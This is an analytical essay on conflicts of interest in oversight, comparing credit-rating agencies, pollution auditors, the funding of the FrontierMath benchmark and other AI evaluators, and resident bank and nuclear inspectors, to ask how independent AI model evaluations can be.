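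Jiang and colleagues used Moody's rating of each bond as a benchmark for S&P's. While S&P still charged investors, its ratings were lower than Moody's on average. After it began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose until there was no longer a difference. Bonds becoming safer would not explain this change, because Moody's would have raised its ratings too.

S&P gave higher ratings only to bonds where its conflict of interest was greater. Jiang and colleagues measured the conflict by the fee S&P could expect and by the issuer's credit quality, since a weaker issuer has more to gain from a generous rating. If S&P had simply relaxed its method, its ratings would probably have risen more evenly.

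This is good evidence, but weaker than the evidence from Gujarat. S&P chose when to switch, and it may have changed other things at about the same time. There was also no back-check. The economists in Gujarat could compare an auditor's figure with measurements of the smoke itself, but S&P's ratings could only be compared with the opinions of Moody's, which issuers were already paying. The study shows that ratings moved in the direction that paying customers preferred, but it doesn't show that they became less accurate, because S&P's earlier ratings may have been too harsh.

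### Ratings before the 2008 crisis

The accuracy of ratings became a public issue when highly rated mortgage investments collapsed. Many of these were collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which pool loans or bonds and divide the income into slices, with some investors taking the first losses and others the last. In a 2011 study that Duflo and colleagues cite, Griffin and Tang compared one rating agency's ratings team, which dealt with new business, with its surveillance team, which monitored CDOs. The surveillance team's judgements were more accurate, and the gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades.

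The two teams shared an employer and a brand, so those can't explain the gap. Closeness to the customer may well explain it, but the surveillance team may also have had better information or more cautious staff, since nobody assigned analysts to the teams at random. A study by Strobl and Xia, which Duflo and colleagues also cite, compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake.

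S&P and Moody's later settled with the US government over inflated ratings of mortgage securities, according to *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025).

### When a good name fails to protect

Rating agencies have long answered such suspicions by arguing that their business depends too heavily on investors' trust to risk it for any single fee, an argument set out in *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness*. If an agency rated bad bonds as good, soon nobody would want to buy its ratings. AI evaluators could make the same argument.

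The argument is sound if customers can quickly discover errors and punish them. But a bond may take years to default, and one default doesn't show that the rating was wrong, since some safe-looking borrowers always fail. By the time a bond defaults, the people who awarded the rating may have collected their bonuses and left. Moody's employees told the official inquiry into the financial crisis that after the company went public, it pushed staff to pursue revenue and market share at the expense of its reputation.

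It also matters who thinks well of an auditor. In Gujarat, the plants hired the auditors, so an auditor could make money by being known among plants as lenient. The regulator needed accurate reports but did not hire any auditors.

Auditors can misuse even a deserved reputation for accuracy. *What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that some Gujarat auditors did good work despite the poor general standard. These auditors seemed to earn more from both audits and consulting, and their clients received fewer costly penalties. The paper suggested that they used their good name to shield selected clients from the regulator, since "Reputation can be built and spent." However, its estimates of pay were imprecise, and good auditors may simply attract cleaner plants or help their clients fix problems.

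Having investors pay for ratings does not remove every bias, because investors who own a bond want its rating to stay high and those who have bet against it want it to fall. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) reports preliminary evidence that a client's position can bias investor-paid ratings, although the bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors. *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings* (Lucas, 2023) argues that ending issuers' payments would not by itself make ratings accurate.

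Rating agencies also earn money from other services. According to Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest*, Moody's earned $2.3 billion from ratings in 2015 and another $1.2 billion from its analytics business. A rule that covered only rating fees would miss conflicts arising from the analytics income. Similarly, paying an AI evaluator a fixed fee from a common fund to test a company's model would miss conflicts arising from any consulting it also sold to that company.

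### How far this applies to AI evaluation

AI companies usually choose their own evaluators, as the plants and bond issuers did, and some pay them. An evaluator can also hope for more work from the same company, or from others that hear it is easy to deal with. The Gujarat study gives good reason to expect that these arrangements can bias results even when evaluators are competent. It does not show that they have biased results in AI, because nobody has yet run a comparable test there.

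One obstacle to such a test is that AI evaluation has no fixed legal limit like the 150 milligrams for dust, which let economists count false passes in Gujarat. AI evaluators more often have to judge whether a safeguard is adequate or a model's abilities are worrying, and if they softened those judgements, there would be no cluster of readings just below a limit to reveal it. A back-check could still work for the measurable parts. If the company keeps the exact version of the model, a second team can repeat the first team's tests on it, whereas pollution auditors cannot go back and measure an earlier day's smoke. But scores also depend on how skilfully and persistently the testers draw out what a model can do, so two honest teams may disagree.

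AI also has few evaluators. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the experiment's first year, and they were interchangeable for most purposes. If only two or three groups can test a model for a particular danger, assigning them at random changes little, and each can expect to deal with the same company again. Randomly choosing which findings a second group will repeat might be more useful, but that would still require a sufficiently skilled second group and someone to pay it.

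Access is the hardest part of Gujarat's system to copy for AI. A court order required the audits, and plants that refused them risked closure, although roughly 30% filed no report in a given year. The college teams could arrive without warning. AI evaluators can't inspect an unreleased model unannounced, and paying them fixed fees from a common fund would not change that. Surprise back-checks would require a law or advance agreement that gave the second team access without having to ask the company each time.

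## FrontierMath and the money behind AI evaluations

A dispute over FrontierMath, a mathematics test, allows a rough version of the Gujarat comparison for AI. In 2024 OpenAI paid for the test, received most of the answers, and then cited a new model's score when it presented the model. The organisation that ran the test withheld some answers, so it could later check whether OpenAI's models did better on the problems whose answers OpenAI had.

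### A benchmark with an undisclosed sponsor

In November 2024, Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that tracks progress in AI, announced FrontierMath, a benchmark, or fixed set of problems for comparing models. A benchmark becomes less useful once its problems leak, because models may have been trained on the answers. Epoch therefore gathered new problems from more than 60 mathematicians. The mathematicians signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch told them not to email about the problems or write them up in online editors. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve, and the leading models at the time solved fewer than 2% of them.

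On 20 December OpenAI announced its o3 model and said the model had solved about 25% of the FrontierMath problems. The same day, a new version of Epoch's paper on the benchmark thanked OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark". Until then, neither organisation had told the public about OpenAI's funding.

In January 2025 a contractor who had worked on FrontierMath posted *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* on the web forum LessWrong. The contractor complained that many contributors did not know OpenAI was paying, and that Epoch did not tell them even when o3 came out. Most people had assumed that the problems would stay private and only Epoch would run the test. One commenter thought some mathematicians had taken part to help the world notice when AI became dangerous, and would not have wanted to give an AI company a target to work towards.

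Meyer (2025), in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, reported that Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic of the industry's claims, wanted OpenAI to explain how it had used the problems. OpenAI had not replied to the same question when the article appeared. An OpenAI employee later denied that the company had used any FrontierMath data to guide o3's development.

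### What Epoch had agreed to

Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised in a reply to the post. He said that until around the time of o3's launch, the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing who funded the benchmark or that OpenAI could see much of it. Epoch had told only some of the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, and it had not named the company. He wrote that Epoch should have made openness with its contributors "a non-negotiable part" of the deal.

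Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* gave a fuller account soon afterwards. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. Epoch could test any company's models on them and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. It also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly, which it had requested before the November announcement but received only in time for o3.

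Epoch AI added that the agreement had never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. In his first reply, Besiroglu had put more of the blame on the contract. Both accounts can be true if the contract barred Epoch only from disclosing OpenAI's name and access. In that case, Epoch could have told every mathematician that an AI company was paying, but it did not tell all of them.

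Epoch's description of its main safeguard changed too. Besiroglu wrote that Epoch could verify scores independently because OpenAI had not seen a "hold-out set" of problems. But Epoch's lead mathematician said at about the same time that this set was still in development. It was therefore incomplete when OpenAI announced o3's score. The mathematician said Epoch could not vouch for that score until it had finished its own test, though he personally thought the score was legitimate. In its fuller account, Epoch said it was finalising 50 held-out problems, and that OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions.

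### Secrecy, access and bias

The secrecy did harm whether or not it affected any score. Mathematicians decided whether to contribute without knowing who would own their work, and the public first heard o3's score without a clear account of OpenAI's role in the test. Epoch has admitted most of this.

OpenAI's privileged access is equally well established, since Epoch says it was exclusive. OpenAI had promised, but only verbally, not to train models on the problems. Several commenters replied that the promise didn't cover the main advantage of having the problems, which is that a company can test dozens of small or half-trained models on them, see which design does best, and develop that one. A rival without the problems has to wait for Epoch to test a finished model. One contributor doubted that even a written promise would help much, because outsiders could hardly check whether OpenAI had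 kept it.

It is much less clear whether the access inflated any result. In April 2025 Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released, and it scored about 10%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*. That was well below OpenAI's 25%, but the model and the test had both changed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists several possible reasons for the gap. OpenAI may have given the model better software tools or more computing time, and it used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290.

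The held-out problems provide a better comparison. If OpenAI's access helped its models, they should do better on problems whose solutions OpenAI has than on the held-out ones. Epoch has published scores on both groups for two later models. Tiers 1 to 3 are the original problems, and Tier 4 is a harder set that Epoch added in 2025.

| Model and problems | Solved, where OpenAI had the solutions | Solved, where Epoch held them back |
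|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4, in either of two runs | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1 to 3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |

The first row comes from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and the others from Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Only the original problems show the pattern expected from an unfair advantage, and Epoch AI reports that neither difference for GPT-5.4 Pro is statistically significant. The Tier 4 comparison is cleaner because OpenAI has neither the questions nor the solutions for the 20 held-out problems, but it has all the questions for the original problems.

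These figures are evidence against a large effect but don't rule out a moderate one. Tiers 1 to 3 have only 53 held-out problems, so by a rough calculation, true scores could be anywhere from 5 points higher on the held-out problems to 25 points higher on the others. The comparison also assumes that the two groups are equally hard. It covers later models, so it can't show what happened with o3 in December 2024.

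FrontierMath also contained errors that had little to do with its sponsor. In June 2026 Epoch corrected or removed 42% of the problems because of these errors, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. An AI-assisted review had flagged many of those problems the month before, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. All the scores in the table come from the uncorrected version. A faulty answer key usually lowers every company's score, because it marks correct answers wrong. It could also help expose cheating, since a model that repeatedly gave the key's wrong answers would be suspected of having seen the key.

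By September 2026 the benchmark was nearly solved. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives that model's score on the corrected Tier 4 as 97.6%, compared with 87.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 83.0% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic did well without the access OpenAI had, so that access can't have been decisive by then.

The evidence therefore shows undisclosed funding and privileged access, but not the third possible harm, a biased result. The first two were still serious. Without a finished set of held-out problems, Epoch had no good way to answer people who suspected bias.

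### What changed at Epoch

Epoch promised to tell the public about industry funding and access to data, and to tell future contributors before they agreed to take part. It now states on its FrontierMath pages that OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it.

A newer project, FrontierMath: Open Problems, avoids part of the difficulty by using questions that mathematicians have not yet solved, so no sponsor can see the answers early. Epoch writes programs that check whether a proposed solution works. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* says that Epoch charges for these programs but offers everyone access on the same terms.

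Epoch still takes money from companies whose models it tests. In July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, paid Epoch to evaluate its model Grok 4 and gave it computing credits. Epoch says it signed no confidentiality agreement and would publish the result whatever it was. Grok 4 scored 2% on Tier 4, though connection failures affected 8 of the 48 problems. This shows that a paid evaluator can publish an unflattering result if the terms allow it, though one such result does not prove that Epoch is always impartial.

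Epoch AI's *Funders* lists several projects with Google DeepMind and further work with OpenAI in 2026, including an audit of FrontierMath's data. But most of Epoch's money comes from grants and donations. Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker, gave it $22.7 million in October 2026. Epoch also keeps part of its reserves in AI and semiconductor shares, so it has a small financial interest in the industry's success, separate from any sponsorship. It describes the shares as part of a diversified portfolio and says gains would give it more to spend when its work mattered most.

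### Who pays for the tests in system cards

FrontierMath is a single case. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, looked for a wider pattern in system cards, the documents that companies publish to describe a model and the tests it went through. The study traced every evaluation cited in 75 system cards to the organisation behind it and that organisation's funders.

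The paper mapped 519 evaluations, of which 68% were internal and the rest, roughly 166, came from outside the companies. The same outside organisations appeared repeatedly in different developers' system cards, and some received money from developers they helped to evaluate. Funding came mainly from a small set of charitable, corporate and government sources, and was significantly more concentrated than if funders and evaluators had been paired at random.

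*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also describes a field with only a few private evaluators, many focused on particular risks, and a small number of government bodies. Commercial firms may now be joining them. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* notes that Anthropic has worked with the consultancy Accenture to set up a full evaluation business.

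The ICML study could map only what evaluators and funders had disclosed, a limitation noted in the paper. Before 20 December 2024, it would have missed an arrangement like Epoch's contract with OpenAI. System cards contain only the evaluations a company chose to cite, so the study would not count a critical outside report that the company ignored. It counts a quick benchmark run and a month-long investigation as one evaluation each.

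The comparison with chance is also a fairly weak test, because few foundations care about testing AI models, and those that do will naturally support the same few groups. With funding this concentrated, losing one or two funders could hurt many evaluators at once, and those funders' opinions about which risks matter may shape what the whole field tests. The study does not show that any evaluator changed a finding to please a funder.

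### From company shares to an evaluator's budget

Money can also reach an evaluator without the company paying anyone. Suppose an early employee of an AI company gives a foundation $5 million worth of the company's shares. The foundation sells some of them each year to fund grants, including one to a non-profit that tests the company's models. If the non-profit published a report so damaging that the share price fell by a fifth, the foundation could have up to $1 million less to give away. The same would be true if an investor had given the shares.

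A single test report will rarely move a share price that far, so this direct effect is probably weak. Donors' opinions may matter more. People who work at a company, or who invested in it early, tend to think well of it. They may sincerely prefer evaluators who seem constructive to those who seem hostile. Over several years, the evaluators they prefer would grow faster, without anyone making threats or asking for changes to a report.

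Most evaluators don't publish enough to show how much of their income comes from people with such ties. An exception is Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems and builds tools for overseeing them. According to Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. Transluce received nothing directly from the companies and had done no paid evaluations as of November 2026.

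More than a third of Transluce's revenue therefore came from people employed by two companies whose models it might test. How much this matters depends partly on how many people gave, which the percentages don't show. A single large donor could cause a crisis by withdrawing, while fifty unconnected donors are unlikely to withdraw together because of one report. Employees of the same company are not quite unconnected, though, since they hear the same news and own the same shares.

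Money from Anthropic's employees could also create a conflict when Transluce tests a competitor's model, because a harsh report on OpenAI, for example, might please some of those donors. Transluce's rules require it to disclose, when it publishes findings about a model, whether it has taken money from the model's developer, the developer's immediate competitors or the employees of any of them. It also bars people with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer's systems, and it owns no shares in AI developers.

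Transluce's published percentages leave out some indirect money. Transluce counts donors as employees only if they worked for a developer when they gave, so the percentages would omit a gift from someone who had resigned the month before. They would apparently also omit a grant from a foundation that an early investor had endowed with company shares. An evaluator that disclosed less than Transluce would unfairly look more independent to a casual reader.

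METR has a stricter policy. It refuses money from the companies and says on its website that it also cannot take donations made by frontier company employees or at their direction. Donations of this kind supplied 38% of Transluce's revenue. METR's money comes from foundations, individuals, pooled charitable funds and the UK's AI Security Institute, with a small part earned from a contract with the European AI Office. As worded, the rule does not exclude donations from former employees or outside investors in AI companies. A pooled fund may also have many donors, and METR would need to know who they were to rule out indirect money entirely.

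### Free tokens as income

METR also uses "significant free tokens" from AI companies. A token is a small piece of text, such as a short word, and companies charge customers by the number of tokens a model reads and writes. GPT-6 Astra cost $50 per million output tokens at launch. Epoch lets a model use up to a million tokens on each FrontierMath problem, so one run through the 326 private problems could cost about $16,000 at that price. An evaluator may need many runs, with several models and different settings.

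Free tokens for testing the donor's own model are fairly easy to defend. The company is covering the cost of the test, and an evaluator could reasonably object to paying the company whose model it is testing. But METR also uses its free tokens for research and engineering, which it would otherwise have to pay for out of donations or do less of. To that extent, the tokens resemble income. METR discloses them but doesn't state their value, so readers can't compare them with its budget.

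A company that stopped supplying tokens could slow an evaluator's work on every subject, including other companies' models. An evaluator can reduce this risk by buying its own computing. Epoch AI says Coefficient Giving gave it $600,000 for that purpose in July 2026. The evaluator then depends on the foundation instead, which is an improvement if the foundation has less at stake in the results. Transluce may also accept computing credits, and promises to disclose them in any research that uses them.

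### Whether a charity in between removes the influence

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that passing money through a charity does not remove the donor's influence. The essay appeared on 28 November, after the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 research organisations, had called on companies to use "meaningfully independent" evaluators. Bak-Coleman mapped the forum's members and their funders and found a recurring pattern in which wealthy people invest in AI companies and also give to charities that support the evaluators.

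The essay then applies the reasonable-outsider test for independence in appearance. METR uses a version of this test in its own conflict-of-interest policy. Bak-Coleman asks readers to imagine that the companies were BP and Shell, and that a charity funded by oil investors paid their inspectors. Few readers would call those inspectors independent.

The oil comparison works well for independence in appearance, the essay's main subject. It is less useful for judging independence in fact, because Bak-Coleman does not identify a finding that an evaluator changed or withheld. Oil investors also don't usually donate out of fear that oil will destroy humanity, whereas some AI donors do have that fear about AI. Such a donor might welcome a damaging report, which would also be a bias, but in the opposite direction from the one the comparison suggests.

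Unrestricted gifts protect the report an evaluator is writing now, because the donor has no right to see it first or to take the money back. Transluce, for example, refuses any funding that would give a donor editorial control or put a subject off limits. But unrestricted gifts, like the trust behind Meta's Oversight Board, do not protect next year's budget.

Bak-Coleman expected others to answer that the donors had sold their shares or transferred them to charity. A donor who sells every share no longer gains if the company does well, although old friendships and loyalties may remain. A donor who transfers the shares to a foundation also gives up the personal gain, but the foundation then has more to spend when the company does well. If the foundation funds evaluators, their direct funder now holds the financial interest. The foundation could end that interest by selling the shares before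 it made any grants to evaluators. Bak-Coleman's answer to both replies is that the public will judge the whole structure and will not look into what each donor did with their shares.

The hardest objection to answer is that evaluators have no better source of money. If Transluce had refused all gifts from Anthropic and OpenAI employees in 2025 and found no replacement, it would have lost 38% of its revenue and probably run fewer tests. METR refuses such gifts and has survived, but it is well known and has many other donors, which a newer group might not find.

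*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) proposes that governments pay for benchmarks as they pay for scientific standards, through public institutes legally protected from the companies they test. Such an institute could have commissioned FrontierMath without giving any developer the answers. It could also pay specialists more to write and judge problems, since the paper suggests that market pay may be too low for work of such public value. Government money has its own risks, because a government that wants its national AI industry to succeed has a stake in the results. Evaluators could lower the risk from any one source by combining public grants, charitable donations and a common fund paid for by the companies, provided that losing any single funder would not close them down.

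## Inspectors who work inside banks and nuclear plants

Even with secure funding, AI evaluators would lack the legal right of entry that bank examiners and nuclear inspectors have. Some of these officials work for years inside the organisations they oversee. People who want evaluators inside AI companies use both systems as models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared the idea with bank supervision, and some bills in Congress would post government evaluators to the companies. But examiners were working inside the largest American banks before the 2008 financial crisis, and inspectors were stationed at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio while acid ate through its reactor's lid.

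### Why the New York Fed's examiners missed the crisis

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York (the New York Fed) is one of 12 regional banks in the US central banking system. It supervises many of the country's largest banks on behalf of the Federal Reserve Board in Washington. Before the crisis, it kept teams of examiners at the biggest ones year-round. They could demand documents and question managers, and the Federal Reserve could fine a bank or order it to change its practices.

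In 2009 the New York Fed's president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why supervisors had missed the financial crisis. Dudley gave him unlimited access, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014), which reprints an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica. Beim's report was meant for internal use, but the official inquiry into the crisis later published it.

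Beim found that examiners had deferred too much to the banks, so they looked less hard for problems and did not follow up forcefully on those they found. One employee told Beim, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." One cause of the deference was a belief, common at the time, that markets corrected themselves, which made supervisors reluctant to press their own views on bankers. Another was the fear of losing the banks' cooperation. An examiner can demand a document, but often needs someone at the bank to explain it, or to mention that it exists.

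The other main problem was inside the New York Fed, where staff were afraid to contradict their bosses and the search for consensus watered down their findings. Suppose an examiner concludes that a bank would run out of cash in a crisis. A colleague thinks the wording is too strong, a manager asks for more evidence, and the final letter recommends only that the bank review its cash planning. The bank receives a much milder message, even though nobody suppressed the finding and each change may have seemed reasonable.

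Beim's report relies on interviews held after the crisis, so it can't show that bolder examiners would have prevented it. But the staff had little reason to invent a description that reflected so badly on their own institution. He recommended hiring expert examiners who were willing to speak up, and encouraging them to do so.

### Carmen Segarra at Goldman Sachs

The New York Fed hired many expert examiners. One was Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with more than 13 years' experience in compliance, the work of helping banks follow the rules. From November 2011 she worked inside Goldman Sachs, examining how it handled conflicts of interest. She looked into a deal in which Goldman had advised the pipeline company El Paso on its sale to Kinder Morgan while owning a large stake in Kinder Morgan.

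Segarra concluded that Goldman had no firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest that met the Federal Reserve's guidance. Her superiors pressed her to change this conclusion. She refused, and in May 2012 the New York Fed dismissed her after seven months in the job. She sued, claiming retaliation, according to ProPublica's *Carmen Segarra's Secret Recordings from Inside New York Fed*. The New York Fed replied that it had dismissed her "based entirely on performance grounds", as quoted in PBS's *Ray Rice video last week today ear opening audio inside Fed*. Goldman said it had long had a comprehensive approach to conflicts, and Segarra's superior had pointed out that the bank's published code of conduct had a section on them. The dispute was therefore partly about what counts as a policy.

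Segarra had secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations, and ProPublica and the radio programme This American Life broadcast parts of them in September 2014. Fortune's *How Wall Street Defies Regulation* (2014) presented her as a courageous examiner whose timid bosses had held her back. The recordings show how examiners talked in private, but they can't establish why she lost her job.

Goldman had agreed to hold some shares for the Spanish bank Santander for a time, which helped Santander meet its regulators' demands. The senior New York Fed examiner at Goldman called the deal "legal but shady", according to This American Life's *The Secret Recordings of Carmen Segarra*. His team prepared to question Goldman about it. After the meeting, one examiner worried that criticism might discourage the bank from disclosing such deals in future, even though the team could have demanded the documents.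 Beim had described the same fear two years earlier. In another recording, a supervisor advised Segarra on how an examiner should talk and act to succeed at the New York Fed.

This evidence comes from one team, and Segarra chose what to record, but it is unusually direct. Outsiders seldom see how supervisors judge a bank, because most of what examiners write about individual banks is confidential.

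A judge dismissed Segarra's lawsuit in 2014 without deciding whether the New York Fed had retaliated against her, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2015. The statute she relied on protects employees who report possible violations of a law or regulation, and the Federal Reserve's guidance on conflicts of interest didn't qualify because it was only advisory. Much of an examiner's work is judging whether a bank's practices are good enough, so a law like this gives little protection to an examiner whose superiors dislike those judgments.

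In November 2014, shortly before a Senate hearing on regulatory capture, the Federal Reserve Board announced a review of whether examiners' views were reaching senior officials, according to ProPublica's *Fed Tapes*. William Dudley, president of the New York Fed, told the senators that supervision was stronger than ever. He said the New York Fed's role was more like that of a fire warden, who tries to prevent fires, than that of a police officer. Two years later, the Federal Reserve's inspector general found that employees' willingness to share their views still varied across regional Reserve Banks and teams.

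A similar weakness appeared in California in 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank failed. The Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had identified many of the bank's problems but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it collapsed, about three times as many as its peers had. Supervisors told the reviewers they had felt pressure to gather more evidence and build consensus before acting.

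### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects US nuclear plants, has stationed resident inspectors at plants since 1978. These inspectors watch the plant's daily work and are usually the first NRC staff to look into an accident or equipment failure.

The NRC employs the resident inspectors and decides on their promotions. Federal rules require the plant to give them "immediate unfettered access", equivalent to that of regular employees, once they have passed identity, security and radiation checks (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014). The plant must also provide an office, for which the rule suggests 250 square feet (FindLaw copy), but the NRC supplies the furniture and communication equipment. Plant employees may not warn their colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. Under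 the NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026), the inspectors at each site should spend at least 50 hours a year on inspections at night, at weekends or on holidays, and avoid a predictable pattern.

Resident inspectors usually live near the plant, where they may meet its employees at school events or in shops. NRC's *Resident Inspectors* (2022) says the agency discourages them from joining social activities that include plant employees. They must also tell their managers about earlier relationships with plant staff or contractors. NRC employees may not own shares in companies on a prohibited list, and the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) reported on an investigation into employees who had broken the securities rules.

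Managers in the NRC's regional offices check the resident inspectors' work. NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities* tells them to speak with the residents several times a week, observe each inspector on site at least once a year, if practical, and record the inspector's objectivity in a yearly appraisal. The managers should also check whether the inspector independently verifies what the plant reports, and tour the plant to see whether the inspector has described it accurately. Each resident must also spend at least a week a year inspecting another site. Seeing how another plant does the same job may help inspectors notice habits they have grown used to at their own.

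The NRC defines objectivity as freedom from "both partiality and antagonism", so an inspector can fail by being too hostile as well as too friendly. Its regional managers ask the plant's managers whether they have had conflicts with inspectors, and must check complaints before acting on them. This protects plants from unfair inspectors, but it also lets the company influence how the NRC sees an inspector, so a cautious inspector might avoid an argument.

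### The hole in the reactor lid at Davis-Besse

Davis-Besse is a nuclear plant on Lake Erie. Its cooling water contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction but can corrode ordinary steel if it leaks. In 2001, after other plants had found cracks in the metal tubes that pass through the reactor lid, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked the plants most at risk to inspect theirs by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, wanted to wait for a refuelling shutdown planned for the following spring. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant, but senior officials agreed to let it run until 16 February 2002.

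In March, workers repairing the lid found that acid had eaten a hole through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick still held in the high-pressure cooling water. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost coolant, and its emergency systems would have had to prevent the fuel from melting.

The NRC's inspector general, who investigates the agency independently of its managers, reported on the delay in December 2002. The inspector general found that officials had made the decision largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. They had also in effect demanded absolute proof of a safety problem before they would act, the report found, although under the rules the company was supposed to provide reasonable assurance that the plant was safe. The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, disputed this and defended the staff's decision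 as technically sound.

The inspectors at the site had also missed the corrosion. In a second report in 2003, the inspector general examined a refuelling shutdown in 2000. A company document from that time described boric acid deposits on the lid, and a photograph showed rust-coloured streaks. NRC inspectors knew of the document but did not recognise how serious the problem was or pursue it. There were other signs, such as rust particles that kept clogging the filters of the plant's radiation monitors.

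FirstEnergy had also misled the regulator about the condition of the lid and how well it had been inspected, which shows that inspectors can have the same access as employees and still be misled. In 2006 the company agreed to pay $28 million to settle a criminal case over false statements to the NRC.

Davis-Besse is therefore poor evidence that resident inspectors grow too friendly with their hosts. According to the inspector general, the inspectors on site mainly failed to understand what they had seen. Officials at the regulator's headquarters made the decision that most clearly favoured the company, so shorter postings for the resident inspectors would not have changed it.

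The warning signs at Davis-Besse built up over several years, and each one could have looked minor, so one current rule is a little worrying. To concentrate on the greatest risks, the NRC forbids inspectors and regional managers to track minor findings or look for trends in them, and leaves that to the plant's own programme for correcting problems. Resident inspectors may still include minor findings when they review that programme twice a year, and could notice a similar build-up then if the plant's records were honest.

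### Longer postings and smaller inspections

At first, resident inspectors had to move after five years. According to NRC (1997), this policy "appears to have contributed" to keeping them objective. But the agency was already planning to try a seven-year limit, which it adopted in 1998. In September 2025 the commission raised the limit to ten years (Safford, 2025, *Staff Requirements*). The current manual applies the ten-year limit to reactor sites, and NRC (2026) extends it to plants that make nuclear fuel.

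In *Recommendation to Increase Resident Inspector Tour Length*, Commissioner Christopher Hanson (2025) supported the change because having to move at least every seven years made the posts hard to fill. This is a serious problem, since an office without inspectors can't provide objective oversight. *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025* (Aird, 2026) reports that seven resident offices fell below 90% staffing in 2025, an improvement on earlier years. But the commission asked only for a later assessment of how the changes affect recruitment and retention, not of whether residents find fewer problems, or report them differently, in their eighth, ninth and tenth years.

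A promotion at the same site still does not restart the ten years, and a former resident should still normally spend at least four years on other assignments before returning to a plant. In 2025 the agency gave itself a red rating, the worst, on its measure of whether residents were getting varied experience to keep them objective. Aird attributed this to the government shutdown late that year and expected the rating to recover in 2026.

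The NRC also reduced its routine inspections in 2026. The agency says every operating plant will keep at least two residents, but teams from the regional offices will be smaller and visit less often. The law firm Morgan Lewis says the changes cut resources for safety inspections by about 38% and for security inspections by 50%. The NRC based the changes partly on data on what each inspection had found and the safety risk of skipping it. There is a reasonable case for both longer postings and smaller teams, but together they mean that a resident may stay longer at a plant while fewer other inspectors take a fresh look.

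### Studies of rotation

Time limits are based on the assumption that long contact makes inspectors more lenient, but experience may also make them better at finding faults. Resident inspectors who leave after five years take with them detailed knowledge of the plant's equipment and people.

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examined nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at factories that supply global brands. Audit teams reported fewer violations when a member had inspected the factory before. This fits the worry about familiarity, although some factories may have fixed what the auditor found the first time. Teams also reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit, which resembles the pattern in Gujarat.

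Accountants provide a cleaner test, because China requires the partner in charge of a company's audit to hand over after five years. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) looked at how often auditors made companies correct their draft accounts. Corrections were more frequent in the departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first. The new partner may have noticed problems the old one had missed, and the old one may have become stricter knowing that a successor would soon see the work. If so, rotation works partly because people expect their work to be checked, and this effect would be weaker for a resident nuclear inspector who can expect to stay another seven years.

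*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) compared federal and state examiners, who take turns inspecting many state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule. Federal examiners downgraded banks about twice as often as state examiners did. Differences between the banks can't easily explain that gap, because both groups judge the same banks and neither chooses when. The study linked the state examiners' leniency partly to concern for the local economy, which suggests that an inspector's employer can matter as much as the inspector's time on site.

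None of these studies followed inspectors who worked at one site every day for years. The NRC could use its own records to compare what resident inspectors report with what visiting regional teams find at the same plants, and check whether the gap grows the longer a resident stays. Without that comparison, its choice of five, seven or ten years rests mainly on judgement and the difficulty of hiring.

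### What a legal right of entry can't protect

Banks and nuclear plants have to admit their examiners and resident inspectors, but an AI company can choose whether to admit an evaluator who works there by agreement.

| | New York Fed examiner | NRC resident | Embedded AI evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | By law | By law | By agreement with the company |
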